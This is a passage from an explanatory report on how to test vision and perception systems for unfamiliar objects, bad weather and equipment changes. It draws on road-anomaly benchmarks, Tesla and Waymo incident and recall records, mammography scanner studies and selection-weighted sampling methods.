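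and average it over stricter and looser rules for how well a flagged region must match the object. The best F1 scores in 2021 were 35% for anomalies and 54% for obstacles. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reached 49% and 70%. *OoDIS* (2024) added a harder test on the same images, in which a system has to outline each unknown object separately. SAFe's average precision there is 18% for anomalies and 42% for obstacles. Part of the shortfall comes from inaccurate outlines, which matter less to a traffic signal than a missed object.

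High scores on this benchmark also don't carry over to busier streets. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025) labelled 980 still images and 1,140 video frames from Indian roads. The unknown objects include tyres, animals, water tanks and deep potholes on the road or within two metres of it. The video comes from a cheaper dashboard camera. The models in the Indian tests below were trained on Cityscapes, which shows European streets.

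| Test | UNO: area under curve | UNO: false alarms at 95% detection | SAFe: area under curve | SAFe: false alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | 96.3% | 2.0% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Indian roads, still images | 55.5% | 92.9% | 32.1% | 16.9% |
| Indian roads, video | 37.2% | 92.4% | 28.7% | 20.4% |

Unknown objects cover 14% of the pixels in the first test and about 2% in the second, so their rarity alone would lower the area under the curve. But false alarms also rose, which rarity cannot explain. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, UNO still detected 79% of the unknown pixels in the still images, but to detect 95% it had to flag nearly every pixel.

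Training on Indian streets brought UNO's false-alarm rate on the still images down to 3.0%, but on the video it was still 89.7%. Laskar and colleagues attribute the difficulty with the video to the cheaper camera. If the town's replacement camera produces poorer images, it could therefore make the unknown flag less reliable even if the street stays the same.

SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds to process each image on a workstation graphics card, and a pedestrian walks about ten metres in that time. It could search recordings for unfamiliar objects, but it is too slow to control the signal.

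### Rare objects from fleet recordings

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses rare objects found in existing driving data, rather than obstacles that testers chose and placed on a road. Most came from a collection of one million scenes. A program grouped the lidar points above the ground into objects, then discarded those that an image model classified as background, such as buildings and trees, and those that an ordinary detector recognised. About 10% of the scenes remained, and people checked these by hand and kept 1,057. With scenes from two smaller collections, CODA has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects in 34 classes, including dogs, pushchairs and many traffic cones.

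The best standard detector had an average recall of 12.8% on these objects, compared with 40.4% on its usual test data. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict rules for how well the box must fit. Under the loosest rule, the detector found 23% of the objects. Li and colleagues also tested a detector designed to report unfamiliar objects as "unknown". Under the same rule, its "unknown" reports covered only 8% of the objects from new classes.

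These figures are too pessimistic as estimates for the road because the program discarded whatever an existing detector recognised, leaving objects that are hard for detectors almost by definition. The same detector's average recall was 10.2% on the filtered scenes alone. The filter also missed many rare objects that people had already labelled in another collection, finding 45% of the large ones and 24% of the medium-sized ones.

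### Road works

Road works, the subject of one robotaxi recall, combine unusual objects with a layout that keeps changing. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) labels 15 types of object, such as barriers, arrow boards and workers, in 7,416 images from 18 US cities. Two detectors that accept any class name had average precisions of 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100. An older type of detector reached 29.9 after training on the dataset's images.

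A supplier can teach a detector much of what it lacks, but training in one city is not enough. Adding images from more cities raised average precision across all cities by 7.4 points. Detectors trained in one city and adapted to others with unlabelled images scored lower than detectors trained on labelled images from all the cities. On a more lenient version of average precision, the gap was 5 points for cones and 21 for vertical panels, whose appearance varies from place to place.

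A system also has to do more than recognise each object. In one sequence, a worker turns a sign from "stop" to "slow", which changes what a driver should do even though the objects are the same. Nearly all the images show daytime and good weather, so the dataset doesn't test systems on road works at night.

### Vehicles that became common after training

Electric scooters are an example of a new class. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021), in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, knew of no existing vision model that could detect scooter riders, although scooters were already common in large cities. They used YOLOv3, a general-purpose detector, to find people, and trained a second network to tell riders from pedestrians. The combined system recognised about 75% of riders.

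The second network alone recognised more than 90% of the riders it received. If the two figures come from comparable pictures, the general-purpose detector passed on at most about 83% of riders (0.75 / 0.9) and missed at least one in six. This is only an indirect estimate of how well an older detector detects scooter riders. The 75% figure also does not separate riders the system missed from those it labelled as pedestrians, whom the crossing signal would still detect.

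A year later, *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (2022) still found little research on the subject and no benchmark with labels for partly hidden riders. Most of the earlier systems it describes were existing detectors retrained or extended for scooters. Such studies show that a supplier can add the class once it has pictures. To learn how its detector handles scooters before it is trained on them, a supplier could keep an old version and run it on later recordings of scooters. The same test would work for delivery robots once they are on the streets.

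### Does a detector that accepts any name solve the problem?

An open-vocabulary detector takes a list of class names as text. It converts each name and each part of the image into a list of numbers, and gives each object the name whose numbers match best. The town could add "delivery robot" to the class names on the day the first one appears, without collecting pictures or retraining the detector, but only if somebody knows that the robots have arrived.

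A vision-language model chooses from a list of class names, and until someone adds to that list, it is as closed as a set of training labels. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested this by running every image twice, first with all class names and then without the names of the objects in the picture. Every answer in the second run is wrong, so a good model should have little confidence in it. For six classifiers, a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run also accepted between 53% and 69% of the wrong answers from the second. The seven detectors did worse. At the same setting, at best about one in five accepted detections was correct.

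The models had probably seen most of these objects in training, and only their names were missing. Listing every name imaginable didn't help, because the models confused classes more when the lists were longer. Some newer detectors need no list from the user, but *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) points out that one such mode still chooses from 4,585 built-in names. *OOVDet* (2026) reports that its baseline detector often gave unlisted objects a listed name with high confidence. The usual scores do not reveal this weakness because, as *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes, they measure only how well a detector matches the user's list.

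A town could instead prompt the detector with a general word such as "object". Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tried several such prompts on 179 images from the Lost and Found dataset, each with one labelled obstacle.

| Detector and prompt | Obstacles found | Other boxes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 154 | 1,888 |
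| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 162 | 2,033 |
| Grounding DINO, "obstacle on the street" | 118 | 1,562 |
| YOLO-World, "object" | 22 | 0 |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 133 | 197 |
| YOLO-World, "obstacle on the street" | 9 | 1 |
| Faster R-CNN (fixed classes) | 37 | 680 |

With a suitable prompt, the open-vocabulary detectors found about four times as many obstacles as Faster R-CNN. But the prompt that seems to describe the task best, "obstacle on the street", was the worst of the three for both detectors. A supplier therefore has to test the exact wording and repeat the test whenever it changes the wording or the model. Some of the other boxes probably contain unlabelled real objects, so the last column overstates the false alarms.

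Mütze and colleagues created objects that no model could have been trained on by combining random dictionary words and using an image generator to replace each real obstacle with the result. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO found 84% of these generated objects, about the same as the 86% of real obstacles.

An object's position seemed to affect detection more than its type. The team painted objects at 2,000 positions in the same street scene and found areas where Grounding DINO repeatedly missed them. Such blind spots also appeared when every object was a "robot", and their locations differed between scenes. A town testing a real delivery robot should therefore drive it over the whole crossing instead of placing it once in the middle.

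The generated objects only partly predict where a system would miss real ones. When the researchers ranked scenes by the number of misses, different sets of generated objects gave almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. The correlation between the rankings for generated objects and real obstacles was only 0.44 to 0.61.

### How often will new kinds arrive?

In all these tests, the tester decides how many unfamiliar objects appear, so the results can help estimate how often the system misses a new class of object, but not how often that class appears in service. Suppose the crossing camera misses 30% of delivery robots. Those misses add 0.003 percentage points to the overall miss rate if robots are one in 10,000 road users, and 0.6 points if they become 2% of road users.

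CODA kept about 0.1% of the scenes in its largest source, and Ghosh and colleagues found road works in 0.4% of one driving collection and 2.3% of another. These shares are weak evidence of how often a system will meet untaught objects, because they depend on the search program, the definition used and the routes driven, and they include only kinds of object that somebody already knew to look for.

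A list of test objects cannot represent everything that might turn up, as Chan and colleagues warn about their own benchmark. Even if a detector found all 31 types of obstacle in the benchmark, and future types were drawn at random from the same pool, it could still miss up to 9% of future types (at 95% confidence). Future types will not be a random draw from that pool, because nobody can sample vehicles that do not exist yet.

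Long-term recordings give a better estimate of how often new kinds of object appear. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next observation is of a kind never seen before by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If annotators go through 200,000 road users and find four kinds that appear only once, such as a horse-drawn carriage, the chance is about 1 in 50,000. The method assumes that the mix of traffic stays the same, so it would not account for a company sending 50 delivery robots into the town next spring.

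## What incidents, recalls and monitored deployments show

Perception systems in service meet conditions that no tester thought to try. Crash reports and recall documents describe the failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. Few of the best-known cases include one.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that drives the car while the driver is supposed to watch the road. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, a check meant to detect when the camera images are no longer good enough and warn the driver.

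In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area of poor visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death.

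According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed more crashes. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Perception and the check on it can fail together because both depend on the same cameras. Suppose a detector misses the car ahead on one foggy approach in 1,000, and the check overlooks one bad view in 20. If the two failures were independent, they would coincide once in 20,000 approaches. If the check overlooks half of the views in which the detector fails, they coincide once in 2,000. A supplier should therefore test the check on the images in which the detector failed, as well as on a general collection of poor images.

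The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Even if the analysis is right, that is a weak result, because the update might not have prevented those three crashes and presumably would not have prevented the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

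Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If the phrase means that the software works from the sensor's raw readings, the method could keep detail that ordinary image processing throws away. It could not restore detail lost to a saturated sensor, or remove fog or dust.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA added six more recent incidents that may be related. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in October 2026, described the investigation as continuing, and NHTSA had not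 announced a recall by then.

In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to early users, promising better detection of standing water and better speed control in bad weather, as Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reported. Findings about the nine crashes may not apply to this version, which still needs to be tested in glare and fog whatever Tesla promises.

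### What the regulator asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 numbered requests to Tesla, several of which amount to a good test plan. In one, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects an object, and the greatest distance at which it identifies the object, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in strength, Tesla has to give physical values such as visibility or fog density.

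Such distances, unlike a single average detection score, can be used to calculate safe speeds. Suppose a car detects a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead in fog and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the system reacts within half a second, the car can stop in time from about 86 km/h. If the driver has to take over and needs 2.5 seconds to react, the limit is about 57 km/h.

In another request, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to warn the driver. The agency also asks for the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust in the data Tesla used to train and test its degradation detection, along with the hits, misses and false alarms.

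To measure exposure, the agency asks for the miles driven each month since July 2024, split by vehicle model and driving mode (such as FSD or manual), but not by visibility. It could therefore calculate crashes per mile with FSD engaged, but not crashes per mile in fog.

According to Tesla's published data, as reported in Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Teslas using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per collision severe enough to trigger an airbag, compared with about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These averages don't show whether severe collisions are more frequent in poor visibility. For example, if FSD averaged 5.4 million miles per severe collision, and 1% of its miles but 10% of its severe collisions were in poor visibility, it would have one every 0.54 million miles in poor visibility and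 one every 5.9 million elsewhere. If 10% of its miles were in poor visibility instead, the two rates would be the same, and the overall average would still be 5.4 million.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but outsiders may not learn much from them. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's public page, and nearly all were either fully redacted or requests for redaction.

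### A robotaxi that detected the flood and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by the US company Waymo came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away and that no one was injured. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

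A test of perception alone would have scored this encounter as a success. The chance that a car enters deep water is

P(enters) = P(not detected) + P(detected) × P(does not stop | detected)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car detects 98% of flooded lanes and stops at 90% of those it detects. It then enters the 2% of flooded lanes it misses and another 9.8% that it detects but doesn't stop for, or 11.8% in total. A perfect detector would lower that only to 10%, so the supplier would gain far more from improving how the car responds to the floods it detects.

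The filing gives no reason why the car continued. The system may have been unable to measure the water's depth, because a camera or lidar registers the surface of muddy water and not the road beneath. In that case, "detected" means only that the system identified water, without the depth estimate it needed to judge whether the car could cross.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a similar, earlier recall. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own field monitoring. The recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release, about a month before the event, up to but not including the 5 November release. An ordinary update can thus introduce a fault into a system that has been in service for years.

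### Closed motorway lanes, before and after a repair

The second recall concerned road works on motorways. Waymo's amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 cases in April and May and a software repair in June. Rivers (2026) reported from later recall documents, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that the failure came back in the autumn.

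| Date in 2026 | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | In Phoenix, a car drove past a ramp closure sign into planned road works |
| 19 April | 5 | The same, again in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo installed new software on all its driverless cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
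| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered closed lanes |

After the Phoenix cases, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising and responding to closures. The filing attributes the later cases, in May, to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the road works, or both. A car that detects every cone can still drive between two of them if it treats something else as the greater danger. A tester would find that fault only by presenting the closure and the other hazard together, which is one of the strongest reasons to study incidents.

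The change of city may also have mattered, since Ghosh and colleagues found that some work-zone equipment varies from place to place. But the filing does not separate recognition failures from errors of priority in the Bay Area, so the effect of unfamiliar equipment is unknown.

The June software was supposed to improve recognition, correct the priorities and slow the car whenever it might be in road works. Waymo resumed motorway trips on 25 June. After the autumn cases, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, and the company withdrew motorway trips nationwide. Chen (2026) reported the new recall on 21 November in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

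The case counts cannot show whether the June repair helped. There were 13 cases in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, when the fleet was larger. But both periods begin and end with incidents, which inflates the apparent rate, and Waymo limited motorway driving during part of the first. A useful rate would divide the cases by the number of closures the cars passed, which the filings do not give.

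The cases were also far from independent. Twelve of the first 13 happened on two days. All the cars run similar software, so a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. Seven cases in one night may therefore count for little more than one when estimating how often closures cause trouble.

Proving that a repair works takes many varied trials. If cars pass 300 independent closures without entering one, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a fleet that passes 50 closures a night would enter one every other night on average. Driving past the same closure 300 times would be much weaker evidence.

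### Narrower limits while the repair is unfinished

Both recalls began with restrictions on where and when the cars could drive. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flood risk was higher. This interim remedy reduced the cars' exposure to floods but did not change how they responded to deep water.

Waymo's flood measures worked only if the company anticipated the flood. Later in the spring, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the weather service had sent a flash flood advisory, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). A videographer for the newspaper got stuck three times on one trip. She said the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed and took the lane with more water under a bridge. Waymo said that its flood measures were in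 place and that advisories were only one of its inputs. It suspended service in the city.

The passenger's account suggests that the car sometimes failed to detect the water, although the San Antonio car had detected it. If so, correcting the decision to drive on would fix only part of the problem. The newspaper also asked what a car would do about a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict, and Waymo did not answer that question.

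When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it carried passengers from 6 a.m. to midnight and warned them that bad weather could interrupt service. A crash record from those months therefore contains no passenger trips between midnight and 6 a.m. If the company later extends its hours, it cannot assume that the earlier crash rate applies to the added ones. The limited hours do not show that its cameras fail at night, since a company may choose such hours because of staffing or demand as well as safety.

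Restrictions also change a system's average miss rate, even when the system itself is no better. In the earlier example, the crossing camera missed 2.56% of pedestrians overall and 25% of those in low sun. If the town stopped relying on the camera whenever the sun was low, and gave everyone a fixed, longer crossing time instead, the camera's miss rate over the remaining time would be about 2.1%.

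### Scanner changes, where somebody counts everyone

Medical imaging shows the effects of changing equipment much more clearly. A breast screening service records how many women it X-rayed and how many it asked back for further tests, and it learns, sometimes years later, which of the women had cancer.

De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial detection model on images from 55,916 women screened over three years in one UK region. With the decision threshold fixed in advance, the model would have called back 48.3% of the women it was tested on. Adjusting the threshold to the local images lowered that to 13.0%, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had called back.

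During those three years, a software upgrade on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women the model would have called back, even though the model itself was unchanged. With a separate threshold for each software version, it would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, or 91%. Because the researchers knew the total, we can calculate a margin of error for that figure, roughly 88% to 94%, which we can't do for Tesla's nine crashes.

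The study ran the model on stored images, so the model's output did not affect who was called back, and the study cannot show how doctors would have reacted to three times as many alarms. But the images came from an ordinary service, and the upgrade was real. The town could run the same kind of test on recordings from before and after a change of camera.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) worked on the repair, in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They found that a new scanner or new image processing can upset the balance between missed cases and false alarms even if the model still ranks patients well. Their method needs no diagnoses from the new equipment. It shifts the new scores until their distribution matches the old one:

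corrected score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

F_old(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of scores at or below s before and after the change. Suppose 5% of women scored above 0.60 with the old software, while with the new software 15% score above 0.60 and 5% score above 0.75. The method converts a new score of 0.75 to 0.60, so the old threshold of 0.60 again flags 5% of women. In tests on mammograms and tissue images, the correction preserved the expected balance between missed cases and false alarms under several realistic equipment changes.

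The correction assumes that the mix of patients has stayed much the same. If a clinic begins to receive more women with cancer, scores should rise, and forcing them back to the old distribution would hide real cases. Similarly, a town that replaced its camera in September, just as school resumed, would not be able to tell from the scores alone whether the new camera or the returning children had increased the number of reported pedestrians. The correction also keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot help where the new equipment's images lack the detail that separated a tumour from healthy tissue.

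Tracking a model's accuracy is not enough to detect such changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) examined chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19 and found that a model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed. The ability to detect a change also depended heavily on the number of images, so detection may take longer at sites that collect few, such as a small hospital or a quiet crossing.

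The effect of a technical change is easier to measure in hospitals than on roads, because diagnoses eventually provide the correct answers and equipment logs give the date of an upgrade. On a road, nobody routinely records the pedestrians a detector missed unless a car hits one or a second observer is counting. These studies are therefore good evidence that a small technical change can disrupt a working model, but the tripling of alarms can't be used to estimate how much a new camera would change a pedestrian detector.

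### How far to trust incident counts

The number of incidents depends on who looks for them and what they count. All nine of Tesla's cases were crashes, and seven of them came from crash reports that US rules require or from the press. Waymo owns its cars, can examine their recordings and reports incursions that hurt nobody. According to Rivers, none of the 11 autumn cases involved a collision, so counting only collisions would have missed them all. Comparing Waymo's 24 cases with Tesla's nine therefore does not show which company's perception is worse.

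Some crashes probably went unreported. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The under-reporting may well be worse for some conditions than for others, because thick fog is easy to identify from a police report, while someone has to watch the video to identify ten seconds of low sun.

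Crash counts also leave out failures that drivers correct. If FSD loses track of the car ahead 100 times and the driver brakes in 95 of those cases, at most five end in crashes. If drivers grow less attentive and brake in only 90, the maximum doubles to ten with no change in perception. NHTSA has asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed a warning about degraded operation from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change could alter the crash count even if the cameras worked as before.

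In other cases nobody yet knows whether perception failed. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, but Digital Trends noted that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If it was, it may have failed to detect the closure, chosen the wrong response or failed to notice that the driver was asleep, and each of these failures would need a different test.

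These records also don't show whether tests on altered images would have predicted the failures. Artificial fog might have exposed a weakness in Tesla's cameras, but the regulator's papers contain no scores from such tests to compare with the crashes. In the San Antonio flood, better detection would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. If the detection distances that NHTSA requested became public, a tester could run the same software in artificial fog of the same density and check whether it stopped detecting a lorry at the same distance.

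## How to collect data that represent real change

A town can calculate the rates missing from incident records if it selects recordings according to a plan and labels some of the uneventful ones. For each operating condition, it needs the exposure (how much the system operates in that condition) and the miss rate, and few collection methods provide both.

### Recording by the calendar

Recording on a schedule all year supplies both. The crossing camera could save two minutes of every half hour, as the researchers at the Aalborg harbour did, which comes to 584 hours a year. Each clip should start at a random moment within its half hour. If school ends at 3.15 and the clips always start at 3.00 and 3.30, the town will never record the busiest minutes of the afternoon.

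Storage is cheap, and most of the cost is labelling. The town can label a random tenth of the clips, but rare conditions will be as rare in that sample as in the full set. If 2% of pedestrians cross in low sun, 10,000 labelled pedestrians will include only about 200 who do. Outages can also bias the sample, because a camera that loses power in storms records no clips in the weather the town wants to know about. The town should log every missing clip and the weather at the time.

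### Going back to the same marks

To set up a reference site, the town paints permanent marks on the crossing and the pavement. Every month, volunteers in the same set of clothes stand on the marks while the camera records, which takes an afternoon. If the detector starts to miss the person at the far kerb, the cause is more likely to be the light, the weather or the camera than a change in who is crossing. Repeated drives along the same route serve the same purpose for vehicles. The data are biased because they represent only the chosen site, and a supplier who knows the marks can tune the detector to them.

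The same painted marks make paired recordings easy. The team films the volunteers on a clear day and again in fog, then compares the results position by position. A fixed camera keeps the view the same, whereas ACDC had to match its images by GPS position. The main expense is keeping people on call until fog arrives. The pairs also contain only what the team can stage, so they leave out unplanned behaviour such as a person running for a bus.

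To test wear, a technician can take a camera that has spent five years on another pole and mount it next to a new one. The old camera has scratches, haze and defective pixels in the combination that service produced. The technician should pack it without cleaning it, and if the two cameras have to take turns, their order should be random. The main bias comes from testing only the cameras that survived. If the town installed 20 cameras five years ago and has since scrapped the six with the haziest lenses, the other 14 will make ageing look milder than it was. Keeping the scrapped cameras for testing avoids this.

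### Travelling to the weather

A company with its own cars can drive to places with the conditions missing from its data. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company's own account of its winter programme, describes regular drives in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra, totalling tens of thousands of miles in snow. Engineers also use closed courses, where a car can lose its grip on ice without endangering anyone, and simulation, which lets them keep testing after the snow has melted. Even so, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and the rarer ones a fraction of a percent.

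The weather a team needs may not occur while it is collecting data. Waymo brought test cars to Denver in September 2025, and the city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, according to Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* The company pointed to the snow and freezing rain its cars had encountered in other cities, but it is unclear how far that makes up for the missing snow in Denver. Hunt (2026) reported that Waymo was still learning how each city responds to snow, including through road maintenance and closures, which affect what a car's sensors detect. The company also said it was adjusting its charging cycles and its pick-up points near snowbanks. None of these accounts gives a detection rate in snow.

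Waymo began carrying public passengers in Denver in September 2026, so this is its first winter carrying them there. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said "we'll see" when asked how the cars would cope with the city's bad weather and road works. Ben Bauchwitz of the research company Charles River Analytics told Smart Cities Dive that it was crucial for Waymo to collect data from all four seasons.

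When crews go out to film particular weather, their recordings can be used to estimate how often a system misses objects in that weather, but not how often the weather occurs. A town whose crew films on 20 foggy mornings and five clear ones should not pool the results, and should estimate how common fog is from recordings made on a fixed schedule. Crews also avoid closed and dangerous roads, so their recordings usually leave out the worst storms.

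### Running a new model silently

Before an update, the town can run the new detector on live images while the old one still controls the signal. Engineers call this shadow mode. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to propose it explicitly for selecting data from mass-produced cars. Shadow mode needs extra computing power, but it puts nobody at risk, and both detectors process the same images.

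The system usually saves only the moments when the two models disagree. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians cross.

| | New model finds | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds | 952 | 8 |
| Old model misses | 18 | 22 |

The models disagree about 26 people. Annotators who label only those 26 can establish that the new model misses ten fewer pedestrians (18 − 8), but not that it misses 30 in all, because they never review the 22 people whom both models miss. Shared misses are likely to be common if the supplier trained both models on much the same footage. The test also cannot show how pedestrians would react to a silent model's decisions, because those decisions have no effect on the street.

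### Saving data when something happens

Car fleets produce far more data than anyone can store, and most of it shows ordinary driving, so many companies save a recording only when a trigger fires. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, distinguish triggers based on rules (such as hard braking), on content (such as a detected animal) and on errors (when the system behaves unexpectedly). They class shadow mode as error-based. Other triggers save an image if it is unusual compared with the existing dataset. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) lists disengagements, collisions and risky manoeuvres as common triggers in industry, and says that such rules generalise poorly to cases nobody anticipated.

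Triggers find failures with little effort, but a detector that misses a pedestrian completely may give no sign of a problem, in which case the system saves no data. Recordings from human drivers have a further bias. An engineer interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) argued that they may not represent what an automated system will meet, because it drives differently.

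### Weighting by the chance of selection

Triggered data also give a false error rate unless the tester corrects for how the frames were selected. Suppose the crossing camera records 100,000 frames and a trigger flags 1,000 of them. Annotators label all the flagged frames and a random 1% of the rest.

| | Frames | Labelled | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
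| Not flagged | 99,000 | 990 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,990 | 205 | | 700 |

Dividing the errors found by the frames labelled gives 205 / 1,990, or 10.3%. This is far too high, because flagged frames make up half of the labelled set but only 1% of the traffic. The remedy is to weight each labelled frame by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ z_i / π_i

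N is the total number of frames, z_i is 1 if the detector made an error in frame i and 0 if not, and π_i is the chance that frame i would be labelled. Each unflagged frame had a 1 in 100 chance of being labelled, so an error found in one counts as 100 errors. The estimate is 700 errors in 100,000 frames, or 0.7%. About 71% of these errors were in frames that the trigger never flagged.

The estimate of 500 unflagged errors is extrapolated from only five. If the frames are independent, the 95% interval for the overall error rate runs from about 0.4% to 1.4%. Labelling every flagged frame was a poor way to measure this rate, because it gave a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for a plain random sample of 1,990 frames. The best split would have been about 107 flagged frames and 1,883 others, with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. The flagged frames are still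 worth labelling to provide training data and to find out what goes wrong.

Weighting each frame by the inverse of its selection probability is safer than reweighting old footage to fit a new town, because the tester sets those probabilities and knows them exactly. Neither method can make up for missing data, so the camera has to keep some unflagged frames. The system also has to record each frame's probability when it selects the frame, because the next software update may change the trigger.

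A tester can also vary the chance of selection from item to item. *Active Testing* (2021) picks examples at random but favours those likely to be informative, then uses weights to correct the bias. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) apply this approach within fixed groups of unlabelled items. They give each group its proportional share of the labels and, within each group, favour the items on which the model seems unsure.

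On a set of handwritten digits where the model's error rate was 1%, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as 900 random ones would. The gain was much smaller elsewhere. On credit defaults, 500 labels gave about the same precision as 710 random ones. On a set of 285 breast cancer cases, favouring uncertain items without the groups was slightly worse than random choice, but adding the groups made it better than random. On another set of digits, the groups reduced the gain. The method depends on the model being unsure where it is wrong, so confident errors make it less efficient, though the weights still keep the estimate unbiased.

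### Looking for change without labels

Software can also examine unlabelled images and suggest which ones to label. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how far an image has departed from good conditions. The method adds a small network to an existing detector and trains the network to place different images close together if the same chain of blur, noise or compression has damaged them, and far apart if the damage differs. An image's score is its distance from the average position of clean images.

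Success is measured by the chance that a random degraded image scores higher than a random clean one, which would be 50% with guessing. With artificial damage, the chance was 89% at the mildest severity and 97% at the strongest. In one collection of real weather, the chance was 77% for dense fog and 69% for heavy snow. Adding artificial weather to training raised these figures to 82% and 72%. Across all three weather collections, results ranged from 64% to 91% without artificial weather in training and from 72% to 97% with it. Becker and colleagues had kept only strongly visible weather, so light haze would probably be harder to detect. A check for bad images that does well on altered pictures can do much worse in the field, just as a detector can.

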